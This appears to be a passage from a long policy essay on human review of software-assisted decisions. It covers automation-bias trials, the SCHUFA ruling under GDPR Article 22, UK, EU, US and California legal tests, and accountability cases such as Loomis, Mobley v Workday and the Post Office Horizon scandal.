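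The system mustn't see the reviewer's answer either. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning, Chen et al.) reports a trial with 70 clinicians. Accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% with conventional resources. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI went second and 3% when it went first. Agreement from a system that has read the clinician's answer is poor evidence that the answer is right.

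Some direct evidence supports requiring reasons for agreement as well as for overrides. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave university students eight AI suggestions for improving a research proposal, four of them deliberately flawed. Students who had to justify each acceptance or rejection adopted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% among those who only had to choose. They also accepted more of the sound suggestions (86% compared with 81%), so they hadn't just become more suspicious. However, many of their reasons were superficial, and officials who write hundreds a week may start to paste in the same sentence. A one-minute explanation would also take up nearly half of a 2.1-minute review.

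An institution can plant test errors, as Dong and colleagues did, to measure how often reviewers catch them, which it can't learn from its ordinary records. If an agency plants 100 errors and reviewers catch 40, the true catch rate is probably between 30% and 50%. The agency should also mix in several hundred results it knows are correct, because reviewers rarely reverse correct results and a small sample won't distinguish a 0.5% reversal rate from a 2% one. Staff must remove the planted refusals before any letters go out. Airport security screeners have long worked with planted images of weapons, but Dong and colleagues did not test whether planted errors keep reviewers alert, so the main reason to use them is to measure the catch rate.

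Institutions can concentrate second reviews on the cases most likely to need them. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the software sent scans with low or intermediate risk scores to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. Screening with the software found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard screening, with the same rate of false alarms. It also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The software also helped radiologists interpret the scans, so the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the second reading. It selected scans by risk of cancer, not by how uncertain the software was, and selecting cases by uncertainty could miss errors in a benefits system, which may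 be confident in cases where its rule is wrong.

Limits on reviewers' workloads have the least direct evidence, but a simple calculation suggests they would help. Suppose the five reviewers spend their 2,100 minutes on 200 of the 1,000 cases, or 10.5 minutes per case, and the extra time raises their catch rate from 40% to 80%. If the agency can pick 200 cases that contain 35 of the 50 errors, about 25 errors remain after review, compared with 49 when reviewers skim everything. If it picks the 200 at random, they contain only ten errors, and about 46 remain. Either way, the other 800 people would get decisions that no reviewer had read.

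## How the law tells advice from decision

European data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone, and it entitles the people affected to an explanation. It gives much less protection to people whose cases an official decides with the software's advice. If reviewers read 200 of 1,000 cases and leave the rest to software, the other 800 people may have legal rights that the first 200 lack. Institutions therefore have an interest in how the law distinguishes the two kinds of decision.

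### A credit score as a decision

The EU Court of Justice ruled on the difference between advice and a decision in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her a score, which Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) puts at 85.96%, and a broad outline of its method. It withheld the factors behind the score and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and its business partners made the decisions.

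The case depended on Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Someone subject to such a decision can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

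Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, writes that companies had generally understood that Article 22 did not apply to them if a human took the last step. On that view, nobody had made an automated decision about OQ, because SCHUFA could neither grant nor refuse her a loan and, as Noguera describes the case, an employee at the lender had the final say.

The court held that the score was itself a decision, interpreting the word broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. The calculation was fully automated. The score had a significant effect because, as the German court that referred the case had found, too low a score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". A credit agency therefore makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it.

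This reasoning made the bank employee irrelevant to whether the decision was automated. The court looked for human involvement at SCHUFA, found none, and treated the lender's behaviour only as evidence of how much the score mattered. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the lender kept formal authority over the loan, and the court applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, which had much of the real authority.

The court wanted to close a gap in protection that opens when two organisations share a decision. If only the lender counted as the decision-maker, it might have a duty to explain the score but generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had reached it, and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain. The ruling puts the duty on SCHUFA, which has the information.

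The ruling didn't ban credit scoring, because SCHUFA could still rely on one of the three exceptions. The court left the German judges to decide whether a national law on scoring was a valid exception, which they seriously doubted because that law covered the use of a score and not its calculation. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a company must explain, in terms the person can understand, how it actually used her data to reach the result. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs her interest against the company's.

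### When the buyer's behaviour settles the question

In his Verfassungsblog article, Nathan Genicot welcomed the ruling but pointed out that a score's legal status now seems to depend on what the buyer does with it. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same woman's score to two banks. One rejects everyone below a cut-off, and the other weighs the score alongside her income and savings. SCHUFA has made a decision about her for the first bank but not for the second, although it did the same calculation both times. It may not know how either bank uses the score, yet it has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data. Employers and insurers use credit scores too, so an agency can't foresee every use.

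Genicot suggests that the law could treat every credit agency score as a decision. The American Fair Credit Reporting Act already requires agencies to disclose a consumer's score and the key factors that lowered it, whatever anyone later does with the score. A rule like this is much easier to apply, but it also covers scores that hardly affect anyone.

The judgment is also unclear about how much reliance is enough. At one point, the court describes a score that plays "a determining role" in granting credit, but its final ruling requires only that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. A score that makes up 40% of a bank's assessment might fit the second description but not the first.

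### The pending reform of Article 22

The EU is negotiating changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing the right in Article 22 with a list of situations in which organisations may make automated decisions. The proposal would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

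The member states' governments have resisted the first change. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed signs that the governments had dropped it. Their May 2026 draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), returned to the language of a right. An explanatory passage kept the Commission's point about contracts but added that a company choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one.

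EU governments agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026), but talks can't begin until the European Parliament has its own. Parliament will probably settle that in February 2027 (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Until the two sides agree on a text, Article 22 applies in its original form.

The Commission's version would make automation easier to justify, but it wouldn't change how the law distinguishes advice from a decision. That version and the governments' drafts of May and June all keep the phrases that the court interpreted in SCHUFA, including "based solely on automated processing", so a score that was a decision under the old text would still be one.

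### Tests based on the reviewer and tests based on the system

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it. Under Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since February 5, 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can also specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

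The new articles allow most significant automated decisions if the organisation tells people about the decision, lets them comment on it and contest it, and provides human intervention. Stricter conditions apply when a decision uses sensitive information, such as the health records in a disability claim. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance published in March, adopts the statutory definition and will inform a code of practice. The regulator's view of the manager who clicks through red-rated job applicants suggests it will look at what a reviewer does with each case.

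British courts may take *SCHUFA* into account but needn't follow it. A British court could therefore focus on the lender's employee, which the Court of Justice did not do. British public law separately requires an official to make reasonable inquiries before deciding (the *Tameside* duty), however much of the work software has done.

The EU's AI Act starts from the system and its purpose. It lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring, recruitment and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. A listed system escapes the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, it must do one of four things:

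- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents
- improve work that a person has already finished
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing a person's assessment
- prepare material for an assessment.

The exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, so the Act is harder to avoid for vendors of scores than for vendors of summaries. A tool that condenses sixty pages of medical letters could qualify as preparation if it doesn't evaluate the claimant, even though the official may never learn what it left out. The vendor itself assesses whether the tool qualifies and must document that assessment.

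The AI Act requires human oversight of systems it labels high-risk, and providing that oversight doesn't remove the label. Vendors must design each system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or stop it. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but KIberblick notes that an amendment in force since July postponed them. For the listed uses, they now begin in December 2027.

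The main American federal test comes from an April 2025 memo by the White House budget office. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Federal agencies must apply extra safeguards to such AI, including an impact assessment, staff training and a chance to appeal. EPA relied on this definition when it classed its comment-summarising pilot as not high-impact.

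Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions, such as those about loans, jobs and housing. Legislators postponed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law still covers technology that materially influences such a decision, so it can apply even when a person signs off on the decision.

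California's privacy agency considered a similar test, covering tools that substantially facilitate a human decision, but dropped it in 2025 after businesses objected. Its final rules cover only technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. The rules don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using covered technology for important decisions must comply by January 1, 2027.

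### One loan score under six tests

Suppose a lender buys scores from an outside company for 1,000 loan applications. Loan officers spend two minutes on each application, looking at the score and the applicant's file, and follow the score 95% of the time. California's rules bind only businesses and the federal memo binds only federal agencies, so the table applies each rule to the same facts at an institution it covers.

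| Rule | What matters | Likely result | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether the lender draws strongly on the score | Automated decision, if low scores nearly always lead to refusal | May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Whether human involvement is meaningful | Uncertain, and automated if officers merely confirm scores | February 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Whether a listed system profiles people or materially influences decisions | High-risk, whatever the officers do | December 2027 |
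| US federal memo | Whether the output is a principal basis for the decision | High-impact on a natural reading, but the agency classifies its own tools | April 2025 |
| Colorado | Whether the output materially influences the decision | Covered | January 2027 |
| California | Whether a qualified person reviews the score and other information, and can change the result | Possibly not covered | January 2027 |

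California's rules set no minimum review time and no maximum rate of agreement with the score. A trained officer who is free to reject the score could meet all three conditions by spending two minutes checking it against an applicant's income, even if she agreed with nearly every score.

The 95% figure also isn't enough to apply SCHUFA's test, which depends on how often a low score leads to refusal. Suppose the score favours refusal for 200 of the 1,000 applicants and approval for the other 800, and the officers depart from it in 50 cases. If all 50 are approvals of people with low scores, a low score leads to refusal in 150 of 200 cases, or 75%, which falls short of "almost all". If all 50 are refusals of people with high scores, every low score leads to refusal. A regulator would need separate figures for the two groups.

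Even a refusal rate of 100% wouldn't prove that the scores caused the refusals, because the officers might have rejected the same people anyway. In Dane County, judges agreed with the bail formula almost as often when they couldn't see its recommendation. A lender could run a similar comparison by hiding the score in a random sample of applications. If officers refused 97% of low scorers when they saw the score and 60% when they didn't, the score would have added 37 percentage points to the refusal rate. With 200 low scorers in each group, the margin of error would be about seven points either way. None of the six rules requires this comparison, although it would be much better evidence of influence than a record of who signed.

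### Human review at Homeland Security

The federal memo presumes that certain kinds of tools are high-impact, but the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has kept several such tools out of that class on the ground that people review their output. According to Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, DHS rebuts the presumption in its inventory of AI uses by stating that it doesn't fully rely on what the tools produce.

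The defence company Anduril makes a surveillance tower used on the US border. It detects moving objects, assesses whether each is likely to be a person, and alerts border agents. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) maintains that the AI merely alerts agents to the presence of something it has learned to recognise. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

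Froude is an analyst at Democracy Forward, a legal group that often sues the Trump administration, and the article is an opinion piece, but its argument about the towers is persuasive. The memo covers "decisions or actions", and sending armed officers to confront someone is an action that can seriously affect that person's rights. An agent can dismiss an alert but receives none when the tower misses someone, which makes the tower a gatekeeper. DHS has a better case about any arrest that follows, because officers can question the person and check documents before they decide.

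The department's reason also sets a higher bar than the memo does. A tool can be "a principal basis" for an action without being the only one, so it may meet the definition even if the agency doesn't fully rely on its output. If anything less than full reliance kept a tool out of the class, almost any human review would be enough to exempt it.

Froude argues more broadly that nobody can review an AI output independently, because people can't unsee what they have read, but this goes too far. It is true to some extent, and the experiments on biased writing assistants support it, but people can't unsee a colleague's memo or a column of figures either. If every influence made an output a principal basis for what followed, the word "principal" would be redundant.

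The memo largely leaves this dispute to the department. Each agency classifies its own tools, and its chief AI officer can waive the safeguards even for tools the agency accepts are high-impact. A vague test is easier to stretch when the institution applying it would also have to do the extra work.

### Why a nominal reviewer is tempting

The Dutch regulator's case against Uber was relatively simple on this point, because the regulator found no human intervention. A company that wants to avoid the same finding can add a person who approves whatever the software produces.

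Suppose a lender handles 100,000 applications a year. Reviewing each one properly, at ten minutes apiece, would take about 16,700 hours. If the lender instead automated its decisions openly, and 5% of applicants asked for a half-hour human review, those reviews would take 2,500 hours. Having somebody click "approve" after ten seconds on each application would take about 280 hours. If the law accepted that click as human involvement, the lender could avoid all the duties attached to automated decisions with a small fraction of the staff time needed to meet them.

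In their 2017 guidelines on Article 22, European regulators warned that an organisation can't escape the article by fabricating human involvement, and said that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human review of some drivers it had accused of fraud was little more than symbolic. But such findings usually come years after the decision, once somebody has complained and obtained evidence of what the reviewers did.

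If the law requires meaningful involvement and regulators enforce it, open automation with reviews on request becomes the lender's cheapest lawful choice. Spending two minutes reviewing each application would take about 3,300 hours, more than open automation would, and might still not count as meaningful involvement. Under open automation, applicants who asked for a review would get half an hour of attention instead of two minutes, but those who didn't know they could ask, or gave up, would get none.

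An organisation has most to gain from a nominal human reviewer where the law forbids automated decisions. An EU benefits agency with no authorising law and no valid consent may not automate its decisions, so presenting its officials as the decision-makers could let it keep using the system. A British lender that uses no sensitive data has less reason to pretend, since it can automate lawfully if it provides the required safeguards. This is an argument for Britain's approach, but under it people lose the general protection against automated decisions and have to rely on challenging them afterwards.

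SCHUFA removes one reason to add a token human reviewer, since an employee at the bank can't change whether the credit agency's calculation was automated. But it may encourage an agency to make lenders promise in their contracts not to draw strongly on its scores, and then to cite those promises when an applicant asks for an explanation. The promises would mean little if low scores still led to refusal nearly every time.

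### When the test covers every spreadsheet

A test based on influence avoids the problem of the nominal reviewer but can cover far too much. Officials use spreadsheets to add up income, calendars to find deadlines and search engines to look up rules, and an error in any of these could change a decision.

Suppose an agency uses 400 such tools, 15 of which largely settle what happens to people. If a proper assessment takes 60 hours, assessing the 15 would take 900 hours and assessing all 400 would take 24,000. If the agency had only 2,000 hours, it could spend five on each of the 400 tools, which would probably produce identical forms. A very broad test can also discourage useful advice. The risk score in the American child protection trial was followed by fewer injuries to children, and a county facing heavy duties for every tool might never have tried it.

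California's rules exclude spreadsheets, calculators and databases by name, unless they replace human decision-making. That condition is needed because simple software can do serious harm. Robodebt's central calculation divided a person's annual earnings by 26, which any spreadsheet can do. The AI Act would probably not have covered it, because the Act applies to systems that infer how to produce their outputs and generally excludes those that only follow rules written by people. Article 22 has no such limit and covers simple arithmetic if it decides the case.

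Legislators could also vary legal duties according to how much a system influences decisions. Telling a claimant that software scored her case, and what the score was, costs little, so that duty could apply to every score an official sees. Article 86 of the AI Act is similar. It entitles people to an explanation of the part a listed high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them, even if an official made the decision. Impact assessments and independent testing cost much more, and could be required only where many outcomes would change if officials didn't see the score. An institution would then gain little by adding a reviewer who changed nothing, because the outcomes would still depend on the score.

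## Who must answer for a decision a machine shaped

A claimant who learns how software scored her still needs someone to correct a wrong decision. The official who signed it, the deployer that chose the software and set the official's workload, and the vendor that built the software can each blame the other two.

Someone challenging a British public body's decision can usually appeal or ask for a review. Otherwise, they can seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether the body acted lawfully. If the court finds the decision unlawful, it can cancel it and make the body decide again. It doesn't normally punish the official or make the decision itself.

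### Giving the decision away

Public law has long limited officials' freedom to delegate their powers. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a board with the power to discipline dockers had let a port manager suspend some of them. The Court of Appeal held the suspensions void because the board had no authority to delegate that power. Ministers have more freedom under *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), which allows civil servants to decide in a minister's name, since no minister could handle every case and Parliament can hold the minister to account for their decisions. This reasoning probably does not cover software, which is one reason legislatures write deeming clauses.

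Parliament can also permit outsourcing. The NCH Bulletin (2014) describes a challenge by three residents to Welwyn Hatfield council, which had contracted out its homelessness decisions to the organisation that managed its housing. The council's constitution barred it from contracting out "discretionary" decisions. Justice Jay dismissed the challenge because a tightly controlled statutory scheme, not the council's discretion, determines whom the council must house. Deciding whether a homeless person is vulnerable takes considerable judgement, so "discretionary" had a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. The legislation on contracting out lets a council authorise another *person*, which can mean a company but not software.

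An official who formally holds a power can also surrender it in practice. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel from good farmland. The housing minister refused permission under a policy of refusing such requests whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court cancelled the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. By the same reasoning, a council would surrender its discretion if it told its officers to refuse every applicant with a low score, even if an officer signed each letter.

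In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed officials to follow a general policy as long as they would listen to anyone with something new to say. A council can therefore start from the software's recommendation. A target that penalises overrides would suggest that the council had stopped listening, as would a run of cases in which applicants produced new facts and no officer reconsidered. A high rate of agreement with the software wouldn't be enough to show this.

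### A duty to find out whether the system works

An official with an open mind can still decide on too little information. *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council* (1977) established that a public decision-maker must take reasonable steps to get the information the decision needs.

Tameside's council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which selected pupils by ability, with comprehensive schools. A newly elected council decided to keep the grammar schools, so it had to select pupils before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education minister thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the original plan. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to find the answer. The minister knew about the threat but hadn't established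 whether the council could run a tolerable selection without the teachers' help, so the order was unlawful.

Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the same duty applies when software materially influences a decision. The official or her authority must then make reasonable inquiries about the case and about whether the system suits the task and produces reliable results. How much inquiry is enough depends on the statute and on how heavily the authority relies on the system. This duty would help people whose cases fall outside Britain's safeguards for automated decisions.

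Homelessness decisions show what the wider duty could add. English councils owe more help to homeless people in "priority need", a group that includes people who are vulnerable because of mental illness. Suppose a council buys software that recommends who is vulnerable, and the vendor reports 95% agreement with experienced officers across 2,000 past cases. Of those cases, 100 involved a serious psychiatric condition, and the software agreed with the officers in only 60 of them. It agreed in 1,840 of the other 1,900, or about 97%. An officer could read a psychiatric patient's whole file and still give the recommendation far too much weight, because the file doesn't include these test results.

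Courts now apply the duty fairly leniently. Huq cites *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over the reburial of Richard III, in which the court said that the authority itself decides which inquiries to make. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, not merely because further inquiry would have been sensible. This is the *Wednesbury* standard, named after a 1947 case about cinema licences. But in *Balajigari* (2019), the court added that the wider an official's discretion, the more important it is that she has the relevant information.

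Paul Craig, the author of a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that *Wednesbury* is enough. Huq reports that Craig would make the duty more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where it threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard can already require more. If an authority relies heavily on a system's recommendation, information about the system's reliability may be so central that deciding without it is irrational.

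The two approaches would probably lead to the same result for a council that had never asked how well its software worked. The results could differ for a council that had accepted the vendor's 95% without asking for separate figures for psychiatric patients. A judge applying *Wednesbury* might find that barely reasonable, while one applying Craig's stricter standard could ask whether the testing was good enough for people who might end up sleeping outside. Craig's approach seems safer for applicants, since an authority that saves money with software has little reason to look for its faults. Huq's doesn't require a definition of AI, so it would also cover simple software like Robodebt's.

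Other cases suggest that the duty can extend to a system. In *Shala v Birmingham City Council* (2007), a homelessness case, the Court of Appeal said that a council had to allow for the fact that its medical adviser had never examined the applicant. In a closer case, *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the police had used facial recognition without ever checking whether it was biased by race or sex, and the vendor kept its training data confidential. The Court of Appeal accepted that the vendor might want secrecy, but held that this didn't excuse the police from their duty to consider equality. That duty comes from a statute, however, while *Tameside* is a general rule that makes it harder for a court to intervene.

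In practice the council has to do most of the testing, because an officer with twenty files on her desk doesn't have time to test software. The council can test it once and give everyone the results, including the kinds of case the software handles badly.

### What *Loomis* let a judge do with a score

*State v. Loomis* (2016) dealt with similar doubts about reliability by requiring warnings. Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. A commercial tool called COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales for reoffending. The judge mentioned the rating, ruled out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five under supervision.

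Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy because its maker, Northpointe, treated the weights as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that he could check the facts about himself that went into the score, and that the judge had other information and was free to disagree with the score. Under the ruling, a judge may consider such a score when deciding whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, but it can't be the deciding factor. The judge can't use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give reasons for the sentence that don't depend on it.

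These limits are hard to apply. A judge who rules out supervision in the community has largely decided on prison. In a serious case, a judge can also easily find independent reasons for the sentence, whether or not the score influenced the decision. The judge in Loomis's case said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, but nobody could test that claim.

The court also ordered that reports containing COMPAS scores include a warning to judges about the tool's secrecy, research suggesting that it might overstate the risk posed by minority defendants, and the lack of a completed study of its accuracy in Wisconsin. On Huq's reading of *Tameside*, the lack of a local study could be a reason to hold a decision unlawful, but the Wisconsin court only required the warning to mention it. The warning doesn't tell judges how much to discount a "high" score. Justice Abrahamson agreed with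 the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem.

### When a vendor counts as the employer's agent

Northpointe wasn't a party to *Loomis*. Derek Mobley, by contrast, has sued the vendor, Workday, whose software handles job applications for many large employers. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday and was rejected for all of them. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

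American discrimination statutes cover employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software company is neither. In January 2024 the court dismissed the first version of the claim, which called Workday an employment agency, but let Mobley revise it, according to Law and the Workplace's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The new version also called Workday an agent of the employers.

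In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the theory that a software vendor can be liable as an employer's agent. The anti-discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer, and earlier courts had held agents liable when an employer delegated one of its traditional functions to them. Rejecting applicants is such a function, and Lin found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated it to the software. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes her view that, on those allegations, the software was recommending some candidates and rejecting others, not just applying employers' criteria in "a rote way".

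An employer can delegate hiring in this sense and still keep formal authority over it. The vendor can be liable because its software exercises some of the real authority. The ruling also addresses a gap in liability for intentional discrimination. *Can AI Discriminate?* describes a hypothetical that seems to have troubled the judge, in which a vendor knows that its tool excludes graduates of historically Black colleges but the employer doesn't. Without vendor liability, an applicant could struggle to hold anyone liable, because the employer didn't intend to discriminate and the statutes wouldn't reach the vendor.

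Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination failed. The remaining claim is *disparate impact*, which means that a neutral-looking practice rejects one group much more often than another without adequate justification. If a tool advanced 250 of 1,000 younger applicants and 150 of 1,000 older ones, the older applicants would advance at 60% of the younger group's rate. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 80% as a warning sign.

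The case against Workday has grown. In May 2025 the judge provisionally let applicants over 40 join an age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 did. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability. On September 14 the plaintiffs asked to proceed as a class action. They cited testimony that people sent 356 million applications through Workday in 2024, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*.

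Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked the judge to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its filings, in which Workday says that it made none of the hiring decisions, that each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that didn't.

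That comparison is weaker than it sounds. Suppose 5% of applicants get an interview when a feature is off and 3% when it is on. The feature cuts their chances by two-fifths, yet almost all applicants would report rejection in both cases. Workday's point about configuration is stronger, because an employer that sets a harsh cut-off may cause a disparity that the same software doesn't cause elsewhere. A hearing on both motions is scheduled for March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone or whether Workday acted as an agent.

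### Who pays when a contract shifts the risk

Holding a vendor liable doesn't release the employer. Sellers quotes a lawyer's summary of the American employment regulator's position: employers are liable for their vendors' mistakes. An organisation that pays compensation may try to recover the money from the vendor, but its contract often limits how much it can get. If a council's contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees of £200,000 and faulty scores lead to £3 million in compensation, the council must pay the other £2.8 million, even if it could not have discovered the fault.

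In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, which often have less power and fewer resources and are badly placed to spot risks. The committee wants responsibility to sit with whoever is best able to prevent harm. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) adds that UK law applies mainly when somebody puts a system to use, which leaves responsibility with users rather than designers.

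Its proposed AI Bill would require everyone in the supply chain to carry out due diligence, depending on their role and the severity of the risk. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, notes that high-risk systems would also need approval before anyone could supply or deploy them. The government made no commitments by the two-month deadline, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. On November 18, a second parliamentary committee listed liability and redress among the gaps in AI regulation, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

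Grading duties by role makes more sense than moving all liability to vendors. A vendor knows how it trained and tested a system, but it can't see that a council gives its officers two minutes per case. Dane County's bail formula predicted poorly for local defendants, and a local test was the best way to find that out. But the person harmed shouldn't have to work out which company caused which part of the mistake. Sill (2026) argues in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes* that agencies should answer for their vendors' AI as well as their own. A claimant could then complain to the agency she already deals with, and the agency could pursue the vendor, as long as the law limited how much of the risk the vendor's contract could shift back to the agency.

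### The nearest human

When an institution and its vendor both escape blame, the blame can fall on whoever was operating the system, as Green warned. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this the *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, a human operator with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

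One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to take over at night with confusing instruments. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion focused on those mistakes. Elish points out that automation had also left pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then gave them control at the hardest moment. The idea applies when an operator's share of the blame is much larger than her share of the control, even if she is partly at fault.

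The five reviewers in the earlier example, who had 2.1 minutes per case, missed 30 of the system's errors each working day, or about six each. Any of those errors could become a scandal with one reviewer's name on the file, although her managers set the time limit and the vendor wrote the software. If she were retrained or replaced, about as many errors would still be missed. The *Tameside* duty partly avoids putting the blame on her, because the authority defends the claim in court and a successful challenge cancels its decision. The authority can still discipline her afterwards.

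### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

From 1999 the Post Office gave the subpostmasters who ran Britain's local post offices an accounting system called Horizon, built by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office generally made the subpostmaster pay it, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data. Some went to prison and others lost their homes. The public inquiry's first volume, published in July 2025, found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result.

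In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament cancelled hundreds more by statute in 2024.

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, prosecutors had to prove that it was. Parliament repealed that requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought it burdensome and expected defendants to be able to raise any doubts. A subpostmaster could do so in theory, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs.

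The presumption also encourages a mistake about probability. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts each month, and the software creates a false shortfall in 0.1% of them, or ten. If dishonest staff cause ten real ones, half the shortfalls are false. A prosecutor could truthfully tell the court that the system is right in 99.9% of branches, yet the defendant would still have a 50% chance of being innocent.

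The presumption was only partly to blame, because prosecutors already had a duty to disclose evidence that might help the defence. The Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had failed in that duty so badly that the prosecutions were an abuse of process. Changing the presumption would still help, because a prosecutor who has to show that software works must look at its faults before the trial. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reform between January and April 2025, and the presumption was still in force when the call for evidence closed. The ministry wanted to separate evidence that software generates, like Horizon's accounts, from routine digital material such as text messages and photographs. That seems sensible, since having to prove that every phone works would slow ordinary trials for little benefit.

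### Records that make a challenge possible

The subpostmasters needed to know what the system had done in their own branches, and a person refused housing or benefits needs similar information about her own case. Shelter's *Priority need refusal letters* explains that an English council's letter must give a homeless applicant enough information to understand the refusal and judge whether to challenge it. If software shaped the refusal, five records would help her do that.

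| Record | What the applicant could show with it |
|---|---|
| System version | A known fault, or a recent update, affected her case |
| Inputs | The software used a wrong date or never received a hospital letter |
| Output | Her score was just short of the cut-off, or the officer misread it |
| Official's reasons | The officer ignored evidence or only repeated the recommendation |
| Any override | A manager reversed an officer who had wanted to accept her |

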